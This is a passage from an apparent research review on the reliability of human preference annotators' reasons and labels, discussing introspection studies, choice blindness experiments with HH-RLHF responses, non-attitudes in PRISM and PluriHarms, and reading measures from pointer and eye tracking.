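An invented example shows how choices can reveal a person's method. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 gets totals of 0.415 for A and 0.405 for B, so they are almost equally likely to choose either. If the same person notes only which home is better on each attribute, A leads by 0.75 to 0.20. Someone who weights the two attributes equally prefers B, by 1.2 to 0.7. Differences like these, collected over 100 choices, help identify the method. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure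 on simulated people whose methods they knew, it identified the correct shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

Only an estimated 40% of participants used the full model. Earlier studies assumed that everyone did, which probably made people seem less self-aware than they were.

After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and whether each shortcut described what they had done. Morris and colleagues then compared these answers with the fitted models.

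| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the fully correct method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the housing studies may slightly overstate how well people reported their choices, because about half of the participants used a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding these participants lowered the correlations only slightly. Participants' accuracy also did not come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked at only the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80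 for homes and 0.42 for films.

The average correlation was higher than experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict it. The scientists' mean forecast was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. They were much more accurate about the share of participants who would name the fully correct method, with a mean forecast of 36%.

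Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Their scores on self-insight questionnaires did not predict their accuracy, so a project could not find its best reporters by asking annotators how well they know themselves.

### What the paid observers could not infer

Participants could have inferred their weights from their choices, as an onlooker could after seeing them pick the larger home 90 times. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired new participants (observers) with the people who had made the choices (deciders). Each observer saw a decider's pairs of options one at a time, learned which option the decider had picked, and clicked on it. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Only observers earned a bonus for accuracy. They also had far more information than the observers in the job-application experiment, who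 had seen only brief descriptions.

The deciders still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.63 and about 0.32 for observers. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct method. General beliefs about how people choose, combined with a record of the choices, therefore can't explain everything the deciders knew. But they can explain much of it, since the observers did fairly well on homes without access to the deciders' thoughts.

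The advantage might come from introspection during the task, or from what deciders already knew about themselves. Someone who has always hated traffic can report that without remembering any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their decider demographically did no better than other observers. This evidence is rather indirect, because two people of the same age and sex can feel very differently about traffic. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights before they see the options, but Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. If answers given in advance are just as accurate, the later reports need not involve any memory of choosing.

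Nisbett and Wilson might not have been troubled by the result anyway. They accepted that people know their own intentions and what they were paying attention to, but classed this as knowledge of the mind's contents, not its processes. Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined these processes. The classification hardly matters when reading annotators' reports, because an annotator who has decided to go by accuracy knows something useful that an outsider may miss.

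### Explaining one choice between two texts

The housing and film tasks were easier to report on than annotation in several ways. The tables divided each option into nine named attributes, and the later questions used the same names. An annotator gets two texts and has to notice differences in tone, structure or accuracy without a list. Morris and colleagues say people may be less aware of attributes that are not spelled out. They also told participants to watch how they were choosing. Annotators working quickly through a batch have little reason to do this, and doing it may itself change how people choose.

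If either result applies to annotators, the film figure of 0.57 is probably the better guide, because fewer people relied on a single attribute and the attributes resemble the qualities of a text. But the film participants saw a rating of how good the dialogue was, whereas annotators have to judge a text's qualities themselves and can be wrong.

There is also a difference in what people had to report. Participants in the experiments described a policy, meaning what they had generally cared about over 100 choices. A written rationale explains a single choice. The two can come apart, because the effect of an attribute on a particular choice depends on its weight and on how much the options differ:

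contribution to choosing A over B = weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose an annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and length a weight of 0.2. In one pair, both responses are equally accurate, but A is longer by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy therefore adds 0.6 × 0 = 0 to A's advantage, and length adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The annotator picks A and ticks "accuracy" as the reason. This is an honest description of their general policy, which is sensible, but it doesn't explain this choice, because only length favored A.

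Morris and colleagues' method can't detect this mistake, because they needed about 100 choices to estimate one person's weights, and a single choice fits many sets of weights. A researcher could show the annotator the same pair again with A shortened, but the annotator might remember the first choice. Showing the shortened version to other annotators would measure the average effect of length, but, as in the detergent experiment, it could not show whether length had influenced this annotator.

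The evidence is therefore better for asking people about their general policy than for asking them to explain single choices. This partly goes against Ericsson and Simon's warning about general questions at the end of a long session, since participants answered such questions after 100 choices and many described their priorities well. They were less reliable about their method, which is closer to what Ericsson and Simon were worried about. So it might be useful to ask annotators after each batch what they had based their choices on, even if they couldn't explain every pair.

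Projects could also use the paid-observer test. A second annotator would see the guidelines, a set of pairs and the first annotator's choices, then estimate how much the first annotator cared about accuracy, length and tone. The researcher would compare these estimates and the first annotator's own report with weights fitted to the choices. If the estimates matched the weights just as closely, the report might be accurate, but it would add little to what the researcher could infer from the choices. The researcher would need to measure each quality separately in every response, whereas Morris and colleagues could read the values from their tables.

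### Criteria, position and ease of reading

Nisbett and Wilson thought that reports would be accurate when the real influence was easy to notice and seemed a plausible cause, and when there were few other plausible causes. A criterion that an annotator deliberately applies can meet these conditions. Someone who checks whether each response's code runs, and picks the one that does, should usually be able to report that this is how they chose.

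The effects of position and order are much harder for people to report. Nisbett and Wilson grouped them with contrast effects, in which the previous item changes how the current one looks, and with anchoring, in which an earlier number or example pulls a judgment towards it. People tend not to consider any of these because they seem absurd as reasons for liking something. Someone choosing a home may know that they cared about the kitchen without knowing that they favoured one side of the screen. The experiments with homes and films don't contradict this, because the fitted models had weights for the nine attributes but none for which option was on the left.

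Fluency, or how easily a text reads, is probably hard for annotators to report as an influence, like position. An annotator may find a smoothly written response more convincing and sincerely report that it was more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen, so annotators may also fail to mention what a response left out. Length falls between the influences that are easy to report and those that are hard. Anyone can see that one response is longer, and the annotator in the rice example mentioned it without prompting, but people may not think of length as a reason for their preference.

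Researchers can measure the effect of position without asking annotators about it, by randomly choosing which response goes on the right. If response B wins 60% of the time on the right and 50% on the left, being on the right raises its win rate by ten percentage points, even if every annotator denies that position made a difference.

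## Post-hoc rationalisation in preference annotation

Suppose an annotator picks response B and says it was "more accurate". They may have noticed a mistake in A and chosen B because of it, in which case the reason is true, though incomplete if B's length also swayed them. Or they may have liked B for its length and thought of accuracy only when asked to explain the choice. This is post-hoc rationalisation, which means giving a plausible reason that was composed after the choice and did not produce it. They may also have had no preference, clicked because the task required it, and then given a reason as if they had one.

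The annotator could type the same words in all four cases. An incomplete or invented reason misleads anyone who relies on it, but the label still records what the annotator preferred. If the annotator had no preference, the label is no more informative than a coin toss.

Researchers usually can't tell these cases apart because they don't know the true reason. One way around this is to ask people to explain a choice they did not make.

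### Explaining someone else's choice as one's own

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. On three occasions, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

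People showed signs of noticing only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly specific questions and let those who claimed to have noticed something pick out the false photographs. Including these later claims, people detected at most 26% of the swaps. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a trick. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

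People explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found no difference in how detailed, emotional or confident the explanations were. Some people named a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn.

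Detection rates depend on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but 18% of those between sad ones. There is therefore no standard rate to apply to annotators reading text.

### Wu's experiment with AI responses

In March 2026, Wu reported a version of this experiment for preference annotation. Wu recruited 50 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and showed each of them 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. The two responses appeared side by side, and the annotator clicked on the better one. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page displayed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the annotator had to type a reason. Four of those ten pages showed the response the annotator had rejected. The page had no A or B label, and the annotator couldn't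 look back at the other response.

Annotators explicitly pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators pointed out none of their four. Wu also sorted the reasons by which response they described.

| Type of reason | Swaps | What it described | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | The swap itself | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recalled | 69 (34.5%) | The response the annotator had chosen | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
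| Accepted | 42 (21%) | The response on the page | Praise for a list of steps that only the displayed response had |
| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Nothing specific to either | "Good response. I like it" |

One of the accepted reasons concerned a question about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The annotator had chosen a response that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning, but the page displayed the other response, which calls Lucifer himself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised the displayed response as specific and accurate, and singled out the remark about brightness. That remark can't be why they chose the response about Venus.

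Accepted reasons like this one are the clearest cases of post-hoc rationalisation in the experiment, and they make up 21% of the swaps, not 91%. The generic reasons would fit almost any response. The recalled reasons are harder to interpret, because annotators described the response they had originally chosen while a different one was on the screen. Wu regards this as implicit memory of the original choice. A simpler explanation is that many of these annotators may have already known what they wanted to write and didn't reread the page. If so, about a third of the reasons came from the original reading, as they should in an honest report, but the remembered detail may still not have caused the choice.

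### What follows for ordinary reasons

Both experiments show that people can give fluent reasons that played no part in their choice, but not that the reasons people ordinarily give are false. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a "radical reading" of their results, on which truthful reports would be the exception. However, annotators shown a swapped response can't give a true reason for choosing it, because they didn't choose it. When they explain an ordinary choice, they may well have a true reason to give. People who always invent reasons could behave the same on the swapped pairs as people who invent them only when their memory fails. The experiments with homes and films are evidence against constant invention, because people in them reported their general priorities fairly well.

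The swaps show that one can't judge a reason by how convincing it sounds. Wu found that the reasons annotators gave for unnoticed swaps were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as much time to write. Discarding short or hesitant rationales will therefore not remove the invented ones.

The swap happened after the click, so the 91% also doesn't measure how many labels were wrong. In the Lucifer pair, the label would still correctly record a preference for the response about Venus. The experiment is a more direct warning for projects that ask annotators to confirm their choices on a second page, since many annotators would apparently confirm a choice they hadn't made.

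To study wrong labels, Wu ran a separate simulation that randomly flipped up to half of the HH-RLHF labels before training reward models on them. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The models' accuracy changed much less. With 30% of the labels flipped, the small model's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points.

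The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the difference. If annotators pick A 73% of the time, the score gap is about 1. After a computer flips 30% of their labels, A wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 59% of the time, which shrinks the gap to 0.37. A still has the higher score, so the reward model predicts A.

None of the flipped labels came from the 50 annotators, so the simulation doesn't measure how much damage choice blindness does. Wu argues that it may do more damage than random errors because it affects close calls most. Flipping the closest 30% of pairs did hurt the reward models far more than flipping the clearest 30%, but Wu did not test with annotators whether close calls are more vulnerable. The evidence that they are came from a third experiment, in which Wu told language models that they had chosen the other response.

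### Did annotators miss the swaps or keep quiet?

We can be fairly confident that most swaps went by without comment, but the exact figure of 91% is less certain. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, even though each annotator saw four. All 18 detections came from 11 people, and the other 39 annotators missed all four of their swaps. If every swap had had the same independent 9% chance of detection, about 34 annotators would have missed all four. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider. Professional annotators may also differ from people on Prolific.

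Wu also defined detection strictly. An annotator had to state that the response on the page was not the one they had chosen; criticising it was not enough. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine annotators who had never objected described the swaps. Counting the 11 who had objected, 20 of the 50 annotators showed some awareness of the swaps.

Language models did the coding. Two of them agreed on every judgment about detection, which is unsurprising because the task is simple. Identifying which response a reason describes is harder, since two answers to the same question are often similar. Four models first sorted the reasons, and a later review by three more changed 13 classifications. Wu reports a manual check of the first round but acknowledges that validation by human coders would strengthen the results. The counts of 69 recalled and 42 accepted reasons are best treated as approximate.

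Some annotators may simply have accepted the page's statement that they had chosen this response. Those who remembered otherwise might have assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Annotators also had to type an acceptable reason, and praising the response on the screen would have been an easy way to give one.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped but don't mention it. They measured the pupils of 64 people choosing between pictures on a computer, since pupils widen with surprise. After eight of the 30 choices, the computer displayed the rejected picture in place of the chosen one. Participants' pupils widened on these trials whether or not they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues concluded that people often notice and keep quiet, which they call covert detection, and described their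 evidence as conclusive.

The evidence from Grassi and colleagues is not conclusive. They grouped the trials afterwards by what people had reported, which left some groups very small. In the first experiment, only 11 people contributed data to one of the unreported conditions. A wider pupil also doesn't show that someone knows what has changed, because a picture can look unexpected to a person who still believes they chose it. The researchers also asked people to identify the swaps from memory, but only after explaining the trick, so hindsight may have helped.

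Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the face experiment had confirmed that choice blindness was real and that people weren't just afraid to speak up. The interviews gave people several chances to mention the swaps, which gives his view some support. But they still depended on people being willing to say what they had noticed, and Grassi and colleagues doubt that willingness. Probably some people miss the swap and others notice it but say nothing.

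Wu thinks the distinction doesn't matter for training, because annotators who keep quiet leave the same data as those who noticed nothing. But it matters a great deal for studying annotators' reasons, because those who keep quiet still know what they chose and might explain it honestly if the page didn't show a different choice. Projects that need these reasons should therefore collect them before displaying the "chosen" response again.

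### Answers with no preference behind them

People in the swap experiments made a choice before anyone interfered with it, but if Ghafouri and colleagues are right that some annotations express no preference, annotators who explain those labels have no preference to describe. Their argument draws on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions often changed a good deal between interviews. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude, and psychologists call a preference formed on the spot a constructed preference.

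Ghafouri and colleagues propose looking for these by asking an annotator equivalent questions and checking whether the answers match. The last column below gives other explanations for a mismatch.

| Check | What inconsistency suggests, according to Ghafouri and colleagues | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same item later | A non-attitude | A weak preference, a slip, or a changed standard |
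| Reword the item | A constructed preference | The new wording changes the meaning |
| Reverse the order of the responses | Carelessness or settling for the first acceptable answer | A close call that position tips either way |
| Compare related items | No coherent view, or an unsettled one | The items differ in ways that matter |

For choices between two responses, the score is the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer. For ratings out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues count answers as consistent if they are within about 15 points of each other. These checks cannot detect an annotator who consistently understands "helpful" in an unusual way, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews for that.

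Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, annotators scored chatbots' responses, and some scored the same response more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Neither analysis used choices between two responses, which limits what the analyses can show about preference labels. An annotator might score a response 60 one day and 80 the next, but prefer it to the alternative both times.

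In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of ratings in which the same annotator had scored responses to very similar prompts at least 15 points apart. In 71 of these pairs, the responses were not identical, so the annotator may have had a good reason to score them differently. The researchers then examined the 44 pairs with exactly the same prompt, response and model, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled preference.

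One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain such a range. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator had in mind.

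The classifications are reasonable guesses, but they depend on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could care about a given item. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, a result their method nearly guarantees. But an annotator might rate a greeting 100 once because it serves its purpose perfectly and 50 another time because it is unremarkable. The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so their figures don't imply that 57% of all ratings reflect no preference.

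PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. However, the analysis used only three such pairs, and a single researcher judged whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

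### How filtering changed the verdicts on harm

The finding that filtering annotators changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm comes from a different measure, which involves neither repeated nor reworded prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same annotator's ratings

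A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator's ratings of prompts on the theme were more alike than their ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

This interpretation is doubtful. Suppose someone rates five privacy prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, which gives a variance of 1,000. If random groups of their ratings have the same variance on average, the ratio of the two variances is 1. But if the lowest-rated prompt asks how schools store grades and the highest-rated asks for help with stalking someone, these are sensible ratings from a person who can tell the prompts apart. Someone who rated all five prompts 90 would have a ratio of 0 and look perfectly consistent.

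Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. To see how this difference affected the verdicts, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the cutoff. The main text gives a figure of 18.6%. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage.

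The flips show that the verdict depends on who votes, but showing that the more consistent annotators were right would require an independent standard of harm. If strict annotators also tend to have low ratios, the filter removes lenient opinions along with any noise. It would help to know how many verdicts flip after removing a random half of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

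### Does inconsistency mean there was no preference?

An inconsistent annotator may have a real but weak preference. Someone who would pick A three times in four gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. Over 20 repeated pairs, the annotator with the weak preference averages 12.5 matches and the coin-tosser 10, and chance often moves either count by two or more. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That many would catch someone who answers at random despite having strong preferences, but would not reliably distinguish a weak preference from none.

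The same problem affects averages over a group. In the memory study described earlier, annotators repeated 68% of their choices after three days. Leaving ties aside, one would expect that figure if everyone had an 80% chance of picking their favourite each time, or if annotators had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64%. In the first case every label carries some information about a preference, while in the second most carry none.

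A preference may not have to exist before the question is asked. Nobody prefers one of two responses before reading them, so every preference label records something the annotator worked out on the spot. But the annotator can already have a standard, such as a liking for short answers or a dislike of factual mistakes, and a preference formed by applying it is hardly arbitrary. Consistent labels don't prove that the annotator thought about the responses, because someone who always picks the longer one will choose the same response when shown the same pair again.

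Repeating some pairs would be more informative if annotators gave their reasons both times. Suppose someone picks A because it is concise and, a week later, picks B from the same pair because it is thorough. They may have changed their mind, but if this happens often, they are probably choosing first and finding reasons afterwards. An annotator may instead want the more accurate response both times but change their mind about which one it is. In that case their standard is stable, but they are unsure how to apply it. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, which would let annotators with no preference say so before anyone asks them to explain one.

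## What interaction logs show about reading and comparing

An interaction log records how an annotator moves through the prompt and the two responses before choosing, so any reason the annotator makes up later can't change the record. Researchers have to turn the logged events into measures of reading, and the results depend on the rules they use.

### From events to measures

Below is an invented log for the rice example. Response A has 40 words. Response B has 200 and needs scrolling.

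| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Prompt and both responses appear |
| 1.0 | Pointer enters the prompt |
| 6.0 | Pointer enters A |
| 15.0 | Pointer enters B |
| 24.0 | Annotator scrolls B as far as the 60% mark |
| 36.0 | Pointer enters A |
| 40.6 | Pointer enters the prompt |
| 41.0 | Pointer enters B |
| 48.0 | Annotator clicks B |

Dwell time, the total time the pointer or gaze spends in a region, is 28.0 seconds for B and 13.6 for A. That is about twice as long for B, but B is five times the length of A. Per word, the annotator spent 0.34 seconds on A and about 0.23 on the 120 words of B that came into view. B therefore got more attention in total, but the annotator read A more slowly.

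Coverage is the share of the words that the annotator read. With only a scroll log, the best available rule is to count a word as read if it appeared on the screen, which puts coverage of B at 60% or less. A word-by-word log allows a stricter rule, such as requiring a minimum time on each word.

The reading path is the order in which the annotator visited the prompt and the responses, and its length is the number of moves between them. This annotator's pointer crossed the prompt for 0.4 seconds on the way back to B. If every crossing counts as a visit, the path is prompt–A–B–A–prompt–B, with five moves. If a visit has to last at least a second, the path is prompt–A–B–A–B, with four. Re-reading means returning to a section after reading another one, so whether the annotator re-read the prompt also depends on the minimum visit time. A loop is a trip from one response to the other and back.

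### Four ways to record reading

| Method | What it observes | How it alters reading | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pointer and scroll log | Pointer position and the text on screen | Hardly at all | The pointer may rest away from the text the annotator is reading |
| Text revealed under the pointer | Which words the annotator uncovered, and for how long | Slows it and prevents a quick look over the page | An annotator can uncover words without reading them |
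| Webcam gaze | Estimated gaze position | Requires calibration and a steady head | Estimates too rough for single words |
| Laboratory eye tracking | Pauses of the eyes, word by word | Requires a laboratory visit and calibration | Recorded positions drift between lines |

*An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* (2015) reports from earlier research on web searches that people may follow each line with the pointer, move it down the page as they read, mark an interesting result with it, or leave it in blank space. According to *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* (2023), one study found the pointer and gaze in the same area at least 75% of the time, but people varied widely. Pointer position may therefore be enough to tell which response someone is reading, but not which sentence.

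Pointer position is more useful evidence of where annotators are looking when chatbot responses are long. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to question chatbots and judge the answers, often two side by side, while a website recorded their pointer position and webcam gaze every tenth of a second. Pointer and gaze positions were weakly correlated for short responses and strongly correlated for longer ones, because people had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. But both positions move down the page during reading, so they would correlate even if one stayed a paragraph behind the other.

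Much webcam gaze data is also missing or unusable. Chang and colleagues used large text, required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%, and still removed 24 of their 83 workers after checking their gaze records and written summaries.

Laboratory eye trackers can record fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes take in text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used one with 24 people who read and judged chatbot responses. On average, people fixated on about half of the words. Even with a laboratory tracker, the researchers had to correct fixations that had drifted onto the wrong line. They also presented the two responses one after the other, so their recordings can't show anyone looking back and forth between them.

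### Revealing text with the pointer

The fourth method blurs everything except a small area around the pointer, so the annotator has to move the pointer to read. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) calls the resulting measure "reveal" time, which is a good name because the computer records when a word was visible but not whether anyone looked at it.

In *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the method on the Provo Corpus, a set of English texts with existing eye-tracking data. Reading times for each word correlated well with the eye-tracking data, and better than times from self-paced reading, another common method. Readers sometimes stopped on individual words and sometimes moved the pointer more evenly, slowing down where the text was difficult.

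In the thesis *Blind Mice*, Carlin-Coleman (2025) used the method to reproduce an eye-tracking result with longer and more complex sentences. People using trackpads had longer reading times than people using mice but otherwise read in much the same way, so an annotator who seems slow may just be using a trackpad.

This is good evidence that the method can find the words that slow readers down. It is weaker evidence of the order in which a single annotator reads a prompt and two responses, which neither study tested. The blur could also change that order, because annotators can't glance across to compare two opening sentences or scan for a heading.

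Researchers also have to decide which pointer stops on a word count as reading. They usually count stops of 160 to 4,000 milliseconds, assuming that shorter ones are the pointer passing over the word and longer ones are distraction. The research group DiLi Lab publishes processing software for the method that uses these limits by default but lets users change them, and one of its examples uses 200 and 3,000 milliseconds.

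The lower limit matters most for people who sweep the pointer. At a steady 250 words a minute, counting five letters and a space per word, the pointer spends 40 milliseconds on each character. A three-letter word therefore gets 120 milliseconds and counts as skipped, even if the annotator read it. Someone who speeds up towards the end of a response will also appear to have skipped much of it.

### What PreferRead found

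De Langis and colleagues used pointer-revealed text to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three annotators per pair. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. They left out the longest tenth of the pairs, but an item still averaged 356 words, including the prompt. The software randomly chose which response appeared on the left and recorded when the pointer entered and left each character.

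De Langis and colleagues combined these times into times per word and discarded stops outside the usual limits. They counted a section as read if the annotator spent at least a second in it. They also removed the 1.9% of trials in which the annotator covered less than 10% of the words.

Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the rejected response in 25.4%. They returned to the prompt about as often as to the rejected response, although the paper's abstract describes returns to the prompt as rare. Few annotators re-read in all ten trials or in none, so re-reading isn't just a fixed personal habit. Annotators did not re-read more often when the two responses were similar in meaning.

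On average, annotators covered 59% of the prompt and 55% of the responses. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in rejected responses (21.71 on average) than in chosen ones (15.63). These two averages must be based on a narrower definition of skipping than the coverage figures, because the responses averaged about 136 words and 55% coverage would leave about 61 of them uncovered.

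De Langis and colleagues plausibly suggest that annotators often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it closely. Annotators showed no bias towards either position, so tiredness by the time they reached the right-hand response would not explain the difference. But annotators may also reject a response because they skimmed the end and missed its best part.

The links with agreement were as follows:

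| Measure | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read any section | More common | Less common |
| Looped between responses | Less common | More common |
| Average path length | 2.42 moves | 2.56 moves |
| Average reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Average word coverage | 58% | 57% |

All of these differences except the one in coverage were statistically significant, but they were small. The gap in path length was about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the re-reading test covered about 3,000 pairs of annotators, its result implies a gap of roughly six percentage points.

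### Why re-reading and long paths can point in opposite directions

Re-reading was associated with agreement and longer paths with disagreement, even though every return to a section makes the path longer. Both can be true because re-reading is a yes-or-no measure, while path length counts every move.

Suppose that annotators who agree make one extra move in 42% of trials and none in the rest, while annotators who disagree make two extra moves in 28% of trials and none in the rest. The group that agrees re-reads more often but has the shorter average path, at 2.42 moves compared with 2.56. These averages match those in PreferRead, but the percentages are invented.

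An annotator might go back once to check a choice they are fairly sure of, or several times because they can't decide. De Langis and colleagues interpret loops as a sign of indecision, and a study of images gives this some support. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence in their choice was low and 0.31 times when it was high. But people also switch simply to compare things. *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* cites a study of shoppers in which 83% of such switches came with a spoken comparison.

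This explanation of the PreferRead results is still a guess, because de Langis and colleagues don't report how many times each group went back. They also define a loop in two ways, as going back and forth at least once and as doing so at least twice. Under the looser definition, the path prompt–A–B–A is both a loop and a case of re-reading, so it would count towards two opposing findings.

The averages are also hard to reconcile. Reading the prompt and both responses once takes two moves, and each section that an annotator re-reads adds at least one more. The three re-reading rates add up to 0.90 sections per trial, so the average path should have at least 2.90 moves, but the reported average is 2.47. Annotators may often have spent less than a second on a whole section, or the researchers may have calculated paths and re-reading by different rules.

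The significance tests don't account for repeated trials by the same person. De Langis and colleagues used standard chi-square and t-tests, which treat every observation as independent, and corrected only for running several tests. With three annotators per item, each annotator's trial belongs to two pairs of annotators. If the test counted each trial twice, removing the duplicates would lower the t-statistic for path length from 3.3 to about 2.3, which might not be significant after the correction.

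Repeated trials by one person could exaggerate or hide the differences, depending on how often that person agreed with others. A mixed-effects model, which gives each annotator and each item its own baseline, would deal with both problems. Papadopoulos and colleagues used such a model for switching, with a baseline for each participant. Until someone reanalyses PreferRead this way, its links with agreement are best treated as tentative.

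### Ending on the chosen response

Among annotators who re-read anything, 74.0% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, but the annotator may only have been moving toward a button rather than re-reading the response.

In PreferRead, annotators use the same pointer to reveal the text and to choose a response. The written description of the interface doesn't include the position of the buttons. If each button was below its response, an annotator who had decided on B might move the pointer through B's text to reach the button. The one-second rule would exclude a quick crossing, but not one in which the annotator paused. Researchers could check this by removing the last movement before each click and counting again, or by having annotators choose with the keyboard.

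Papadopoulos and colleagues had people choose with the keyboard, so there was no on-screen button to reach. People's gaze still began shifting towards the image they would choose about a second before they pressed the key, a pattern known as the gaze cascade effect. By the time they pressed it, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. The last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. Since people tend to finish on the option they choose even without a button, it is more plausible that annotators in PreferRead really did look last at the response they chose. However, looking at an image is not the same as re-reading a response, and the buttons may still have inflated the 74.0%.

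### Does looking longer cause the preference?

The people in the image study also looked slightly longer at the image they chose, for an average of 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13, and returned to it more often. Where they looked first did not predict their choice.

Looking longer at an option may help cause a preference for it. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gaze can influence preferences as they form, and some models of choice multiply each option's value by the share of time the person spends looking at it. Suppose A is worth 6 to an annotator and B is worth 4. If they spend 40% of the time looking at A and 60% looking at B, both come to 2.4 and they could choose either. If the shares are reversed, A leads by 3.6 to 1.6.

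The preference may also come first. An annotator who already likes B might finish reading it because they enjoy it, or return to it to confirm their choice. The gaze cascade fits both explanations, since people may look at an image because they are about to choose it.

A third possibility is that people slow down over difficult or strange text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that they spent more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, the reverse of the pattern for images. The difference was small, a fifth of a standard deviation. The "rejected" labels also came from the original dataset, not from these readers, so the result doesn't show that people look longer at responses they themselves reject.

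The two patterns may not conflict. The preferred responses were longer, so annotators could spend less time per word on them but more time in total. For example, a 60-word response read at 0.50 seconds a word takes 30 seconds, while a 50-word response read at 0.55 seconds a word takes 27.5 seconds.

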